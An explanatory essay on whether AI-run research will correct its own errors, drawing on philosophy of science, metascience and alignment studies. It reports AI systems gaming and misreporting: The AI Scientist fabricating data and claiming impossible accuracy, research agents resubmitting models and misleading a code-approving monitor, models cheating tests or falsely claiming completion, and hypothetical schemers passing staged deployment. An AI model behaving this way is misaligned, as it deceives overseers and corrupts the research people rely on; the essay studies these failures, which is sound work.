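# Will AI-assisted research correct its own errors? What the record of science suggests

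## What it means for research to correct itself

Self-correction in science is the tendency of a research community to find its errors, announce them and stop relying on them. Few people who use a scientific result have checked it. A doctor prescribing a drug has not rerun the trial, and an engineer looking up the strength of an alloy has not tested a sample. Both assume that somebody would have noticed if the result were badly wrong. People increasingly make the same assumption about research done largely by AI systems, which can produce papers and code faster than anyone can read them. If nobody can check every AI-generated result, can people trust the research process to remove the errors?

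Some defenders of self-correction make a claim about where inquiry would end up if it never stopped, while others make a claim about how long errors usually last. How long errors last can be measured, and most of the measurements come from metascience, the empirical study of how people do, check and use research.

### Converging on the truth in the long run

The strong claim comes from Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher who also worked for decades as a scientist. He granted that experimental testing may give a wrong answer at any given stage, "yet the further application of the same method must correct the error". Bakalis (2010), in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce’s Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*, traces how Peirce developed the claim. In 1878 and 1883 Peirce made it only for induction, meaning the testing of a theory against experience.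 By 1898 he applied it to all types of inquiry. From 1903 he made it for three kinds of reasoning used together: abduction (guessing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact), deduction (working out what else would follow if the hypothesis were true) and induction.

The easiest case is statistical. Suppose a drug does nothing, but a trial produces a favourable result of the kind that luck alone produces one time in twenty. If researchers repeat the trial, the chance of another such fluke is one in twenty, and the chance of two more in a row is one in 400. Researchers who keep repeating the trial will find out that the first result was a fluke. *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (Mayo, 2017) defends Peirce along these lines. On Mayo's reading, a hypothesis passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have signalled an error had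 the hypothesis been false.

People tend to forget the part about signalling an error. Without it, they can accept a claim just because nobody has found anything wrong with it, an inference Peirce called the "pooh-pooh argument". Mayo counts the absence of a known flaw as poor evidence unless there is some reason to think a flaw would have come to light. If a thousand AI-written papers have no reported errors, a reader can conclude almost nothing from that without knowing how hard anyone looked.

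Philosophers have criticised Peirce's thesis harshly. In a well-known chapter, *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* (1981, first published in 1973), Laudan split the thesis into two claims, that scientific method will in the long run refute a false theory, and that science has a method for finding a replacement closer to the truth. He complained that Peirce needed to argue for all the methods of science but did so almost entirely for induction. This gap is real, because repeated sampling will converge on the proportion of red balls in an urn, but nothing comparable shows that researchers who have rejected a bad theory will think of a better one. Bakalis replies that the three kinds of reasoning correct errors when researchers use them together, though even this defence gives up Peirce's further idea that inquiry must converge on the truth.

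The statistical argument has a problem too. The drug example works only if the repeated trials don't share a fault, such as a badly calibrated instrument that gives the same wrong reading every time. Somebody also has to run the repeats, publish them whichever way they come out, and pool them. In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, Romero (2016) simulated scientific communities that did replicate and pool their results, and found that whether the same statistical methods reached the correct estimate depended on the community's social structure. Romero's dissertation on the same thesis examines several parts of that structure, including the reward for being first and the standards for publication.

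Science corrects its errors partly through its method and partly through social arrangements, and an AI system might take over the method without the arrangements. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*. They include peer review, criticism, replication and the accountability of scientists among the things that make science reliable, and they note that fabricating data puts a scientist's career at risk but carries no risk for an AI system.

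### Dropping errors in useful time

Most people who call science self-correcting make a more modest claim than Peirce did. They mean that scientists usually find and drop their errors soon enough for it to matter. The sociologist Robert Merton gave this view its classic support in 1942, when he described "organised scepticism" as one of the norms of science. It requires scientists to withhold assent and scrutinise every claim by the same logical and empirical standards, whoever makes it.

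A norm does not guarantee that anybody follows it. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, starts from Merton's picture and asks what share of published findings is correct at any given time, which he calls the credibility of science. Even if that share eventually approaches 100%, it can fall for long periods along the way, and nobody knows how long we would have to wait to be 90% or 95% sure of seeing an improvement. One of his examples is phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, which began in 1796 and prospered for much of the following century.

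Ioannidis thinks that flying planes and ever-faster computers are weak evidence that science is getting things right, and he seems to be correct. Such successes show that some results are correct, but not how many are wrong. If a field doubles its output of correct results while tripling its output of wrong ones, it has made progress but become less trustworthy. Any technology that makes papers easier to produce raises the same worry.

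To see how often correction happens, Ioannidis sorted the positive findings of psychology by whether the finding was right and what became of it afterwards. His rough estimates were these:

| | A replication gets it right | A replication gets it wrong | Nobody replicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding is right | up to 1% | far below 1% | 43% |
| The finding is wrong | up to 1% | 2% | 53% |

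The bottom row adds up to 56%, a figure that Ioannidis took from the psychologists Harold Pashler and Christine Harris. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies detect a real effect 35% of the time, which gives 35 true findings. With the usual 5% rate of false alarms, the other 900 hypotheses give 45 false findings. So 45 of the 80 findings, or 56%, are wrong.

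Only the bottom left cell shows proper self-correction, and it holds at most one false finding in every 56 or so. The inputs are guesses, and Ioannidis says the share of false findings that go unchallenged could be anywhere from 30% to 95%. The table also describes only one field in 2012. But the guesses hardly affect the overall pattern. Nearly all findings fall in the right-hand column because very few researchers were replicating studies.

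### Four steps, and the chance of completing them

"Correction" sounds like a single event, and it is more useful to take it apart. Imagine a paper reporting that a soil additive raises wheat yields by 12%, when in fact someone had pasted a column of the spreadsheet one row too low. For the error to go away, four things have to happen:

1. Somebody notices that something is off.
2. Somebody confirms that the paper is at fault, and that the person who noticed has not simply made a mistake of their own.
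3. Somebody announces it, in a place where readers of the paper will see it.
4. The people who relied on the result take the correction up, so that the farm adviser stops recommending the additive.

The process can stall at any stage. A laboratory that fails to get the additive to work may simply move on, which is common when the aim was to use the result. Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*, distinguish a diagnostic motive for repeating other people's work from an integrative one. A researcher who only wants to build on a technique has little reason to find out who was wrong, let alone publish the answer. Even when a failed replication is made public, other researchers may not take it up, and von Hippel (2023), in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, describes how influential findings often remain influential afterward.

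Since each step depends on the one before, the chance of a full correction is a product of conditional chances:

P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(confirmed, if noticed) × P(announced, if confirmed) × P(taken up, if announced)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a research community notices 80% of its errors and succeeds half the time at each of the three other steps. It would fully correct 10% of its errors (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1).

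The product also shows which improvements would help most. Suppose an AI reviewer noticed every error. The first factor would rise from 0.8 to 1, and the chance of full correction from 10% to 12.5%. Raising any one of the other three factors from 0.5 to 1 would bring it to 20%. These numbers aren't evidence about real science, but they are a reason to be careful with the claim that better error detection alone will fix the literature. The formula leaves out cases where researchers stop believing a result without anybody confirming or announcing an error, which protects only the insiders who heard the gossip.

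The same calculation can include time. If an error has a 10% chance of being fully corrected each year, it has about a 65% chance of being gone within ten years. At 1% a year, the ten-year figure is about 10%, and it takes 69 years to reach even odds. Peirce would be right in both cases, because any fixed yearly chance above zero eventually leads to correction. But the difference matters a great deal to a patient taking the drug in the meantime. In practice, the yearly chance probably shrinks as attention moves elsewhere, so correction would take even longer.

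### Reproducible, robust, replicable, retracted

A correction mechanism is any practice that removes errors, such as peer review, replication, criticism or retraction. Writers use several related terms loosely, so an everyday example will help define them. Someone times their journey to work for a month, taking the bus on some days and cycling on others, and concludes that cycling is six minutes faster.

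Reproducibility means that the same analysis of the same data gives the reported result. The flatmate works out the two averages from the same list of times and also gets a difference of six minutes. Robustness means that other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. If the flatmate leaves out the day of the snowstorm, or compares medians instead of averages, the bicycle is still faster by about six minutes. Replicability means that a new study of the same question with new data gives a similar result. To test this, the flatmate has to time another month of journeys.

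A result can pass the easier checks and still be wrong. If the kitchen clock runs slow and the cyclist always takes the start time from it, the six-minute result will be perfectly reproducible and probably robust. Only new data, timed with another clock, would show the fault. The distinction will matter for AI because rerunning code is much easier to automate than growing another field of wheat.

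A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. It is similar to a product recall. When a manufacturer announces that a toaster may catch fire, the toaster stays in use until its owner hears about the recall and unplugs it.

### The stages of an AI research pipeline

An AI research pipeline is a system in which AI models carry out several linked stages of research, with or without people in between. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of such systems up to June 2026, divides the work into eight stages. Suppose somebody asks a pipeline to find a way to improve a small language model's arithmetic. A model first proposes an idea, such as changing the order of the training examples. It searches the literature to see whether anyone has tried this. It then writes the code, runs the experiments and interprets the results.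 It makes the tables and figures, then writes the paper. A model acting as peer reviewer criticises the draft, and another responds and revises it, perhaps after running more experiments. Finally, the system turns the paper into slides, posters and posts for people who won't read the paper itself.

Some of these systems are quick and cheap. Kong and colleagues mention The AI Scientist, which produced complete papers for about $15 each, and FARS, which finished 100 papers in 228 hours. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes Carl, a system built by the company Autoscience Institute. Reviewers for an AI conference, who did not know what Carl was, accepted three of four papers it had written with varying amounts of human help.

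Each stage works from the previous stage's output, and Kong and colleagues warn that early errors can grow as they pass down the chain. For example, code can run without an error message while implementing the wrong algorithm. The numbers it produces look ordinary, and the table and text based on them are tidy and fluent. By the time a reviewer sees the paper, the error is three stages back. A doctoral student who both wrote the code and made the table might have noticed that the figures were odd.

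Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues found something of this kind in a test that Undark reports. They added noise to a dataset so that near-perfect accuracy was impossible, then gave it to a later version of The AI Scientist. The system reported 95% accuracy, and sometimes 100%. Apparently it had at times made up its own dataset and analyzed that instead, while the finished paper named the original data.

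Research pipelines that run without human involvement were not yet dependable in mid-2026. Kong and colleagues found that they did not consistently meet the acceptance standards of major venues. They recommend that AI take over the more mechanical parts of retrieval, drafting and coding while researchers stay responsible for experimental design and judgement. How much of its work a field can automate also depends on what it studies, because experiments that run entirely on a computer are far easier to automate than those that need a hospital ward.

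### Judging the output and judging the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people could come to trust results from such a system without redoing the work. Carlsmith's focus is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He distinguishes two ways to judge whether an output has a certain property, such as accuracy. Output-focused evaluation examines the output itself, while process-focused evaluation examines whatever produced it. A physicist can evaluate a string theory textbook by reading the chapters and following the derivations, but nearly everyone else has to rely on the reputation of the professors who wrote it and on whether other physicists reviewed it.

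Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because an ordinary person would struggle to invent one that good. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, in code review, a manager's checks may be good enough to catch an employee's honest mistakes but useless against bugs the employee is trying to hide, so the value of the checks depends on knowing something about the employee.

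Process-based trust means accepting a result because of how people or machines produced and checked it, without verifying the result itself. This is common, and Ought, an organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier telescopes of its kind to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. For a scientific paper, the process also includes what happens after publication. Somebody who trusts a paper because "science corrects itself" is trusting that errors will be noticed, confirmed and announced, and that other researchers will take the corrections into account. How far that trust is justified depends on the chance that all four happen, which is roughly the product of their separate chances.

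It is harder to trust AI the way we trust a telescope, by understanding how it works, because the steps inside a large model are mostly opaque. Some of the process can still be inspected. Undark reports Shah's proposal that journals and conferences audit the logs and code behind AI-generated papers, which might expose an invented dataset that the finished text conceals. Where the process can't be inspected, people have to rely on a track record. Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation as a question of generalisation, of how a system will behave on work people can't judge, given how it behaves on work they can. If experts can mark physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, they can train a model on level one, test it on level two, and take success there as some evidence about level three. Carlsmith adds that this doesn't work on a system that deliberately manipulates the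 evidence, since it could do honest work only on the problems people can mark.

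## The case that automated research will correct its own errors

The most careful arguments for this view come mostly from people who want AI to do alignment research. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, has argued for a version of it since 2022. Because people may never work out on their own how to align a system far smarter than they are, Leike proposes that they first build an AI about as good at alignment research as they are, make sure they can trust it, and then have it work on the harder problem.

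For this to work, people have to be able to tell whether the AI's research is good. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, holds that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. In one encouraging result, the three trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who had the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to look right while being wrong. But the three warned that an AI assistant could amplify its own subtle biases.

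Checking work is often easier than doing it, just as a crossword answer is easier to recognise than to find. In the discussion under Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a reader objected that this stops being true once an AI optimises its work to please reviewers. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is sound, another one in a hundred has a fatal flaw that reviewers can't see, and reviewers reject the rest. An AI that keeps proposing until the reviewers approve will give them a bad plan half the time, even if each proposal is easy to review.

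Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, gives a more recent version of the plan. Leike reports that Anthropic's model Claude was by then writing almost all of the research code, and thought an automated alignment researcher was in sight. For results that take research taste to judge, Leike proposes letting models try many things, filtering the findings, and having models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Leike also admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult tasks that can't be reliably graded, and that automated alignment research is one of them.

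### From experiments to everything else

Carlsmith starts from the history of science, in which people have a fairly strong record of evaluating research in fields like physics and biology, with clear progress and a lot of agreement among recognised experts. Carlsmith credits this to experiments, which keep testing ideas against new data, and to formal methods, which let a mathematician check whether a proof holds. Disputes are harder to settle in fields with less of either. Economists, for example, often can't run controlled experiments.

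Much alignment research is experimental too. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Researchers can inspect and alter the inside of a model far more easily than a brain, and they can repeat experiments quickly because the experiments run on computers. Carlsmith concludes that people should be able to evaluate AI-run experiments of this kind about as well as they evaluate biology.

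The next step is to use those experiments to get better at evaluating work that neither experiment nor proof can settle, such as an argument about how a future system might fail. Carlsmith suggests several ways to do this. Developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether a debate between two AIs helps those people notice them. They could also train a model only on data up to a certain date and score its forecasts of what happened next.

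People will be unable to check some work even with help. For that work, Carlsmith falls back on generalising from the work they can check, as with the graded physics problems. Automated researchers could run such tests on a huge scale, recording how a model behaves in thousands of situations and looking for rules that predict its behaviour in new ones.

This inference would fail if the model were scheming, or deliberately misleading the people who test it, so Carlsmith sets scheming aside for most of the argument. The inference also assumes that the unmarked work resembles the marked work, which is a modest assumption when moving from hard physics problems to harder ones but might not be when moving from physics to philosophy. The marks must also be right, because a model that learned to produce errors the marker misses would still appear to generalise well.

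The historical record is also weaker support than it looks. It shows that experts can usually tell good experimental work from bad when they try, but Ioannidis's estimates for psychology suggest that hardly anyone was trying. Most of the scientists behind that record also weren't trying to deceive their colleagues, and Carlsmith accepts that people would need higher standards to evaluate AI systems that might try to deceive them. He argues that success is possible, writing that "we have a real shot", but he calls failure "unfortunately plausible".

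### Auditing the whole published record

In *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (2025), Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes predicted that AI systems would soon be able to check every published scientific paper for mistakes, given enough computing power and access to the full texts. Kaurov studies science in society in Wellington, and Oreskes is a historian of science at Harvard. They expect such an audit to find some fraud and far more ordinary errors.

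Some of these tools were already in use when Kaurov and Oreskes wrote. ImageTwin and Proofig scan millions of figures for duplication and manipulation. Other programs search for "tortured phrases", the garbled wording typical of paper mills, businesses that sell quick publication to academics. The Black Spatula Project was exploring whether AI models could find algebraic inconsistencies in published proofs. Kaurov and Oreskes therefore describe partial screening as already happening and the complete audit as a forecast.

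An audit would mostly help with noticing errors, the first of the four steps to a full correction. The later steps can still fail. Kaurov and Oreskes investigated a widely cited safety review of the weedkiller glyphosate, which looked independent until court documents showed that Monsanto employees had ghostwritten it. Even after this was exposed, the review continued to influence citations, policy documents and Wikipedia pages. An AI audit could similarly find many such papers without stopping people from using them.

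Kaurov and Oreskes also think people may see an AI auditor as impartial, perhaps rightly, which could give its findings more weight than a rival's criticism. But the possibility worries them too, because an anti-science group or a company could run the audit and use the results to discredit science in general.

### Records, reruns and reputations

AI agents might also be better than human researchers at correcting errors. An agent can log every command, including steps that a person would forget to write down. It can repeat an old computer experiment for a few dollars, when a human researcher couldn't spare a month to do it. It also has no career built on the result in question, as a human researcher may.

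Automated research is already partly well documented, since developers can and do save everything an agent types. But these records may not show why the agent acted as it did. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* mentions that Anthropic caught an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leaving out of its written reasoning key information it had used to produce its answers.

Research is also easy to rerun, at least when it takes place on a computer. But running the same code on the same data again tests only reproducibility. Replicating a result many times, as Leike suggests, is more informative if the repeats use new data and different methods.

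The point about reputation is the weakest of the three. AI systems have no careers to protect, but their training can also discourage them from admitting errors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work". Greenblatt said that even when models notice that something might be wrong, they are "a little bit defensive about it". Researchers should therefore measure whether AI systems admit their errors rather than assume that they do.

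### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from experiments in which AI agents did alignment research and a test measured their success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in 2026, describes nine agents looking for ways to train a strong model without correct answers to learn from. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as one trained on the correct answers. A method tuned by people scored 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

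In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested agents on a larger set of problems. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, each in a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score, shared the result with the others, and started again.

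Three to five benchmarks decided the score for each behaviour. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% after, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

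Several rules made it harder to succeed by cheating. The agents never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method in a short paper before training, and they couldn't change it after seeing the result. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any way that mattered. Shah and colleagues found this sort of mismatch in The AI Scientist.

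The agents improved all ten behaviours, though by very different amounts. For each behaviour, the last column of the table describes an extra benchmark that the agents never worked on.

| Behaviour | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | Text adventures that reward unethical choices |
| Deception | States what it privately knows is false | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
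| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | A new family of disguises |
| Social bias | Lets demographic group drive what it writes | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | A different privacy law |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | New games |
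| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten unseen benchmarks. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Another AI then invented new scenarios and tried to provoke the bad behaviour over one, three or five turns of conversation, and the trained models did better in almost every case. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered.

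The check for side effects was less reassuring, because it would usually miss a loss smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The score for following instructions fell in all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every drop was small enough to pass. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand tries. The process probably let a real fault through ten times, and the fault is noticeable only when someone looks at the results together, as Chen and colleagues did in their appendix.

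They also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all of them, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was partly luck, as the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

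In a smaller trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit of all ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

A second monitor read the full log of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, so easy reruns can introduce errors as well as expose them. Other agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents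 more determined to cheat might tamper with the scoring.

Chen and colleagues considered these tasks comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark decides whether a fix works. They contrast them with hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They cite *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, for the danger that an automated researcher's errors will pass unnoticed in such tasks. Chen and colleagues' study is good evidence that AI research can weed out its failures when people have built a suitable test, but they don't claim that this extends to open-ended work.

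### Fallible judges

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that this difficulty won't go away. If a company automates capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, the results eventually show up in measures like revenue or, later, global chip and electricity production. People can evaluate alignment only by their own judgement, which may be wrong. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. Capabilities research may therefore just be easier to automate, and no amount of effort on alignment would change that.

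Benchmarks don't fully resolve this, because somebody has to choose them. In the August study, people picked the ten behaviours and approved each benchmark after reading about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. If nobody has thought to test for a dangerous behaviour, the agents have no benchmark to improve on.

Carlsmith's essay has a partial answer. Companies also face evaluation problems in capabilities research, where models already cheat on coding tasks, and have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems. The solutions might carry over to alignment research, though possibly too late to help. Carlsmith basically agreed with the commenter, replying that it was very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. Carlsmith was also very worried that the least cautious developers would push ahead too early, and thought it extremely important to hold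 back the development of more capable AI, probably with the help of norms and laws.

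## The case that errors will go uncorrected or be corrected too late

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes the most detailed argument that errors will go uncorrected or be corrected too late. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving wrote it in May 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They assume that the AI agents doing the research have no hidden objective, though the agents may still occasionally cheat on a test. They also set aside the possibility that the agents find no way to align the next system, because the developers would then know they had failed. Even with these concessions to the optimists, they argue, the research could persuade a company that a dangerous system was safe.

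### From many results to one verdict

In the plan they examine, a company starts with an agent it has good reason to trust. Many copies of that agent work with people to study how to align the next, slightly more capable agent. Somebody then combines the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the new agent and has it help assess its successor. People do less of the research each time, and in the later rounds they resemble a funding body reading reports from its grant holders.

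Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the means to do serious harm as a test, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a substitute reveals about what the powerful AI would do if it could cause serious harm, and that judgement is especially hard to check.

Even if no paper contains a mistake, researchers can also go wrong when they add up the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each report evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a scheming agent would pass each paper's test one time in three. If the tests are independent, it would pass all ten about once in 59,000 tries. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and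 a scheming agent would then pass every test, it would pass all ten at least 10% of the time. A hundred more papers based on the same theory wouldn't bring that below 10%.

This is a problem for the optimistic view even if people are good at judging experiments. Carlsmith thinks they can evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as ordinary science, but that may be true of each of the ten papers and not of their combined evidence. A company could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most. That would make the evidence easier to combine, but the conclusion would then depend on the agent's choice.

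Both judgements are hard-to-supervise tasks. A lack of clear criteria does little harm by itself. It is hard to say exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, yet people label such photographs reliably enough for developers to train a model on the labels. But when human judgement is systematically wrong, a model trained on people's approval learns their mistakes, and a human reviewer with the same blind spots approves the result.

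### Why the surviving errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that research by people has these weaknesses too, but they give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find.

The most important reason is probably optimisation pressure, which a reader raised under Leike's post. Training on human feedback removes only the errors that people notice. Current models do produce work that looks better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false proofs, and reports that oversell unfinished work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But researchers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. The claim that errors will get steadily harder to spot is a prediction, and it is hard to test because the evidence would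 be errors that nobody has found.

AI agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make and that a reviewer might not think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it as scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The example is hypothetical, but models can already recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways that a reviewer would never check. Once reviewers know about a mistake like the file name, though, they can check for it in every project.

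Using many copies of one model adds two more reasons why errors might go uncorrected or be corrected too late. The copies share weights and training data, so they may make the same mistakes, though researchers have to measure how much this sharing makes their errors coincide. The copies can also produce so much research that nobody can trace all the connections between the papers behind an assessment.

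The remaining reason is that the solution for a superhuman system might depend on concepts people can't understand at all, so even a patient and suspicious reviewer couldn't find the errors in it. This is entirely a forecast, and Bowkis and colleagues offer no present-day example.

They expect these problems to get worse when agents also design the metrics. People designed the score that Anthropic's nine agents raised to 0.97. If the agents had designed it, a flaw in the score could have misdirected every method they developed afterward.

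### What rescued physics from the aether

Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief for a long time before correcting it. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. They gave up this idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues credit such corrections to iteration, in which researchers propose ideas, build on them, refute some and revise the rest. Like Carlsmith, they think iteration works best in fields where hypotheses are easy to test.

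Eighteen years passed between the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity, but the delay did little harm because nobody's safety depended on the aether. Errors in an AI safety assessment need to be found before deployment, because once a company has relied on a wrong assessment and deployed a misaligned system, it may be too late for finding the error to help.

Companies can, however, deploy a model in stages, first to their own staff and then to a few customers, and watch what it does. Each generation should also be only a little more capable than the last, so people should be able to survive a mistake about an early one and learn from it. Bowkis and colleagues concede that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Their claim that alignment lacks safe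 feedback therefore seems too strong for today's systems.

Staged deployment exposes the faults that a model shows when little is at stake. A model that behaved well until it had a real opportunity to do otherwise would pass every stage, and its good record would make people more confident in the wrong assessment. This behavior is more plausible in later models than in earlier ones. The value of staged deployment therefore depends on whether misaligned systems misbehave early, and the encouraging evidence that they do comes from systems whose misbehavior people can still detect.

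### Would anyone believe the assessment?

In the forum discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that people would be fooled, because they will know that AI-generated research contains mistakes, even if they can't tell where, and will trust it less. Millions of AI papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. The main harm would be wasted effort, though some people would see what they want to see and become falsely confident.

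This seems right about cautious readers, and it makes the most alarming version of the argument less likely. But people would have to discount the research by roughly the right amount, and a company in a hurry to deploy has a motive to discount it too little. Discounting each of the ten papers separately also misses an assumption that all ten share. Another participant had been building a tool to address this. Each project came with a one-click rerun and a list of the datasets it shared with other projects, so that a fault in one dataset would count against every project that used it. No version had yet been good enough to replace the participant's usual way of working.

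A reader who verifies AI systems that operate in the physical world thought the hard part was smaller than the paper implies, because engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests cover, and turn each failure into a routine check. The reader accepted that these methods wouldn't help anyone combine correlated evidence and would work poorly on a system that behaves differently under test.

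Another reader thought the paper was too optimistic and drew a comparison with the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, analysts priced bundles of loans with a formula called the Gaussian copula, using correlations they had estimated from a period when house prices only rose. Each model was reasonable on its own terms, but the combined result was catastrophically wrong once conditions changed. Better arithmetic would probably not have helped, because nobody involved had any incentive to question the framing of the problem. If the comparison is right, even a perfect method for combining AI-generated evidence would not protect a company from problems its researchers never thought to ask about.

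Bowkis and colleagues want AI agents that do hard-to-supervise alignment research reliably the first time; they don't conclude that people should keep AI out of the field. Developers might achieve this reliability through the generalisation from easier tasks that Carlsmith describes, or by splitting a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think neither method is ready. With the second, the parts would still need judgement, and nobody has a good way to recombine them when their uncertainties are correlated. Irving and Pfau have since joined the founding team of Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent, which is investing heavily in automated research and hopes that theory will help it choose which directions to pursue.

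### One model as author and checker

In a reply to Leike, Pfau argues more generally that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, so individual scientists don't need especially good judgement. A field that hands its research to one model, or to a few closely related ones, loses that protection. People also can't isolate the risky judgements and inspect only those, because even an agent that is just writing code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention.

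Jeannot (2026), of the French research institute Inria, builds a wider case on the same idea in *The Industrialization of Research*. Jeannot describes a closed loop in which agents based on the same model form the hypothesis, design the experiment, analyse the data and validate the result. An error made at the start therefore never gets an independent check. When another copy of the model repeats the study, Jeannot calls the outcome an "echo". Developers may then train the next model on the published result, and the error becomes an assumption behind new hypotheses. Science ultimately depends on raw evidence from nature, such as a detector signal or a patient who doesn't respond as predicted, and each layer of automation moves people further from that evidence.

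Chen and colleagues have already used the same model for their agents and for the monitor that approved the agents' code. But hidden benchmarks decided whether a method had worked, so the loop was not closed in Jeannot's sense. Jeannot predicts that errors will build up from one generation of models to the next, but no measured case supports this yet.

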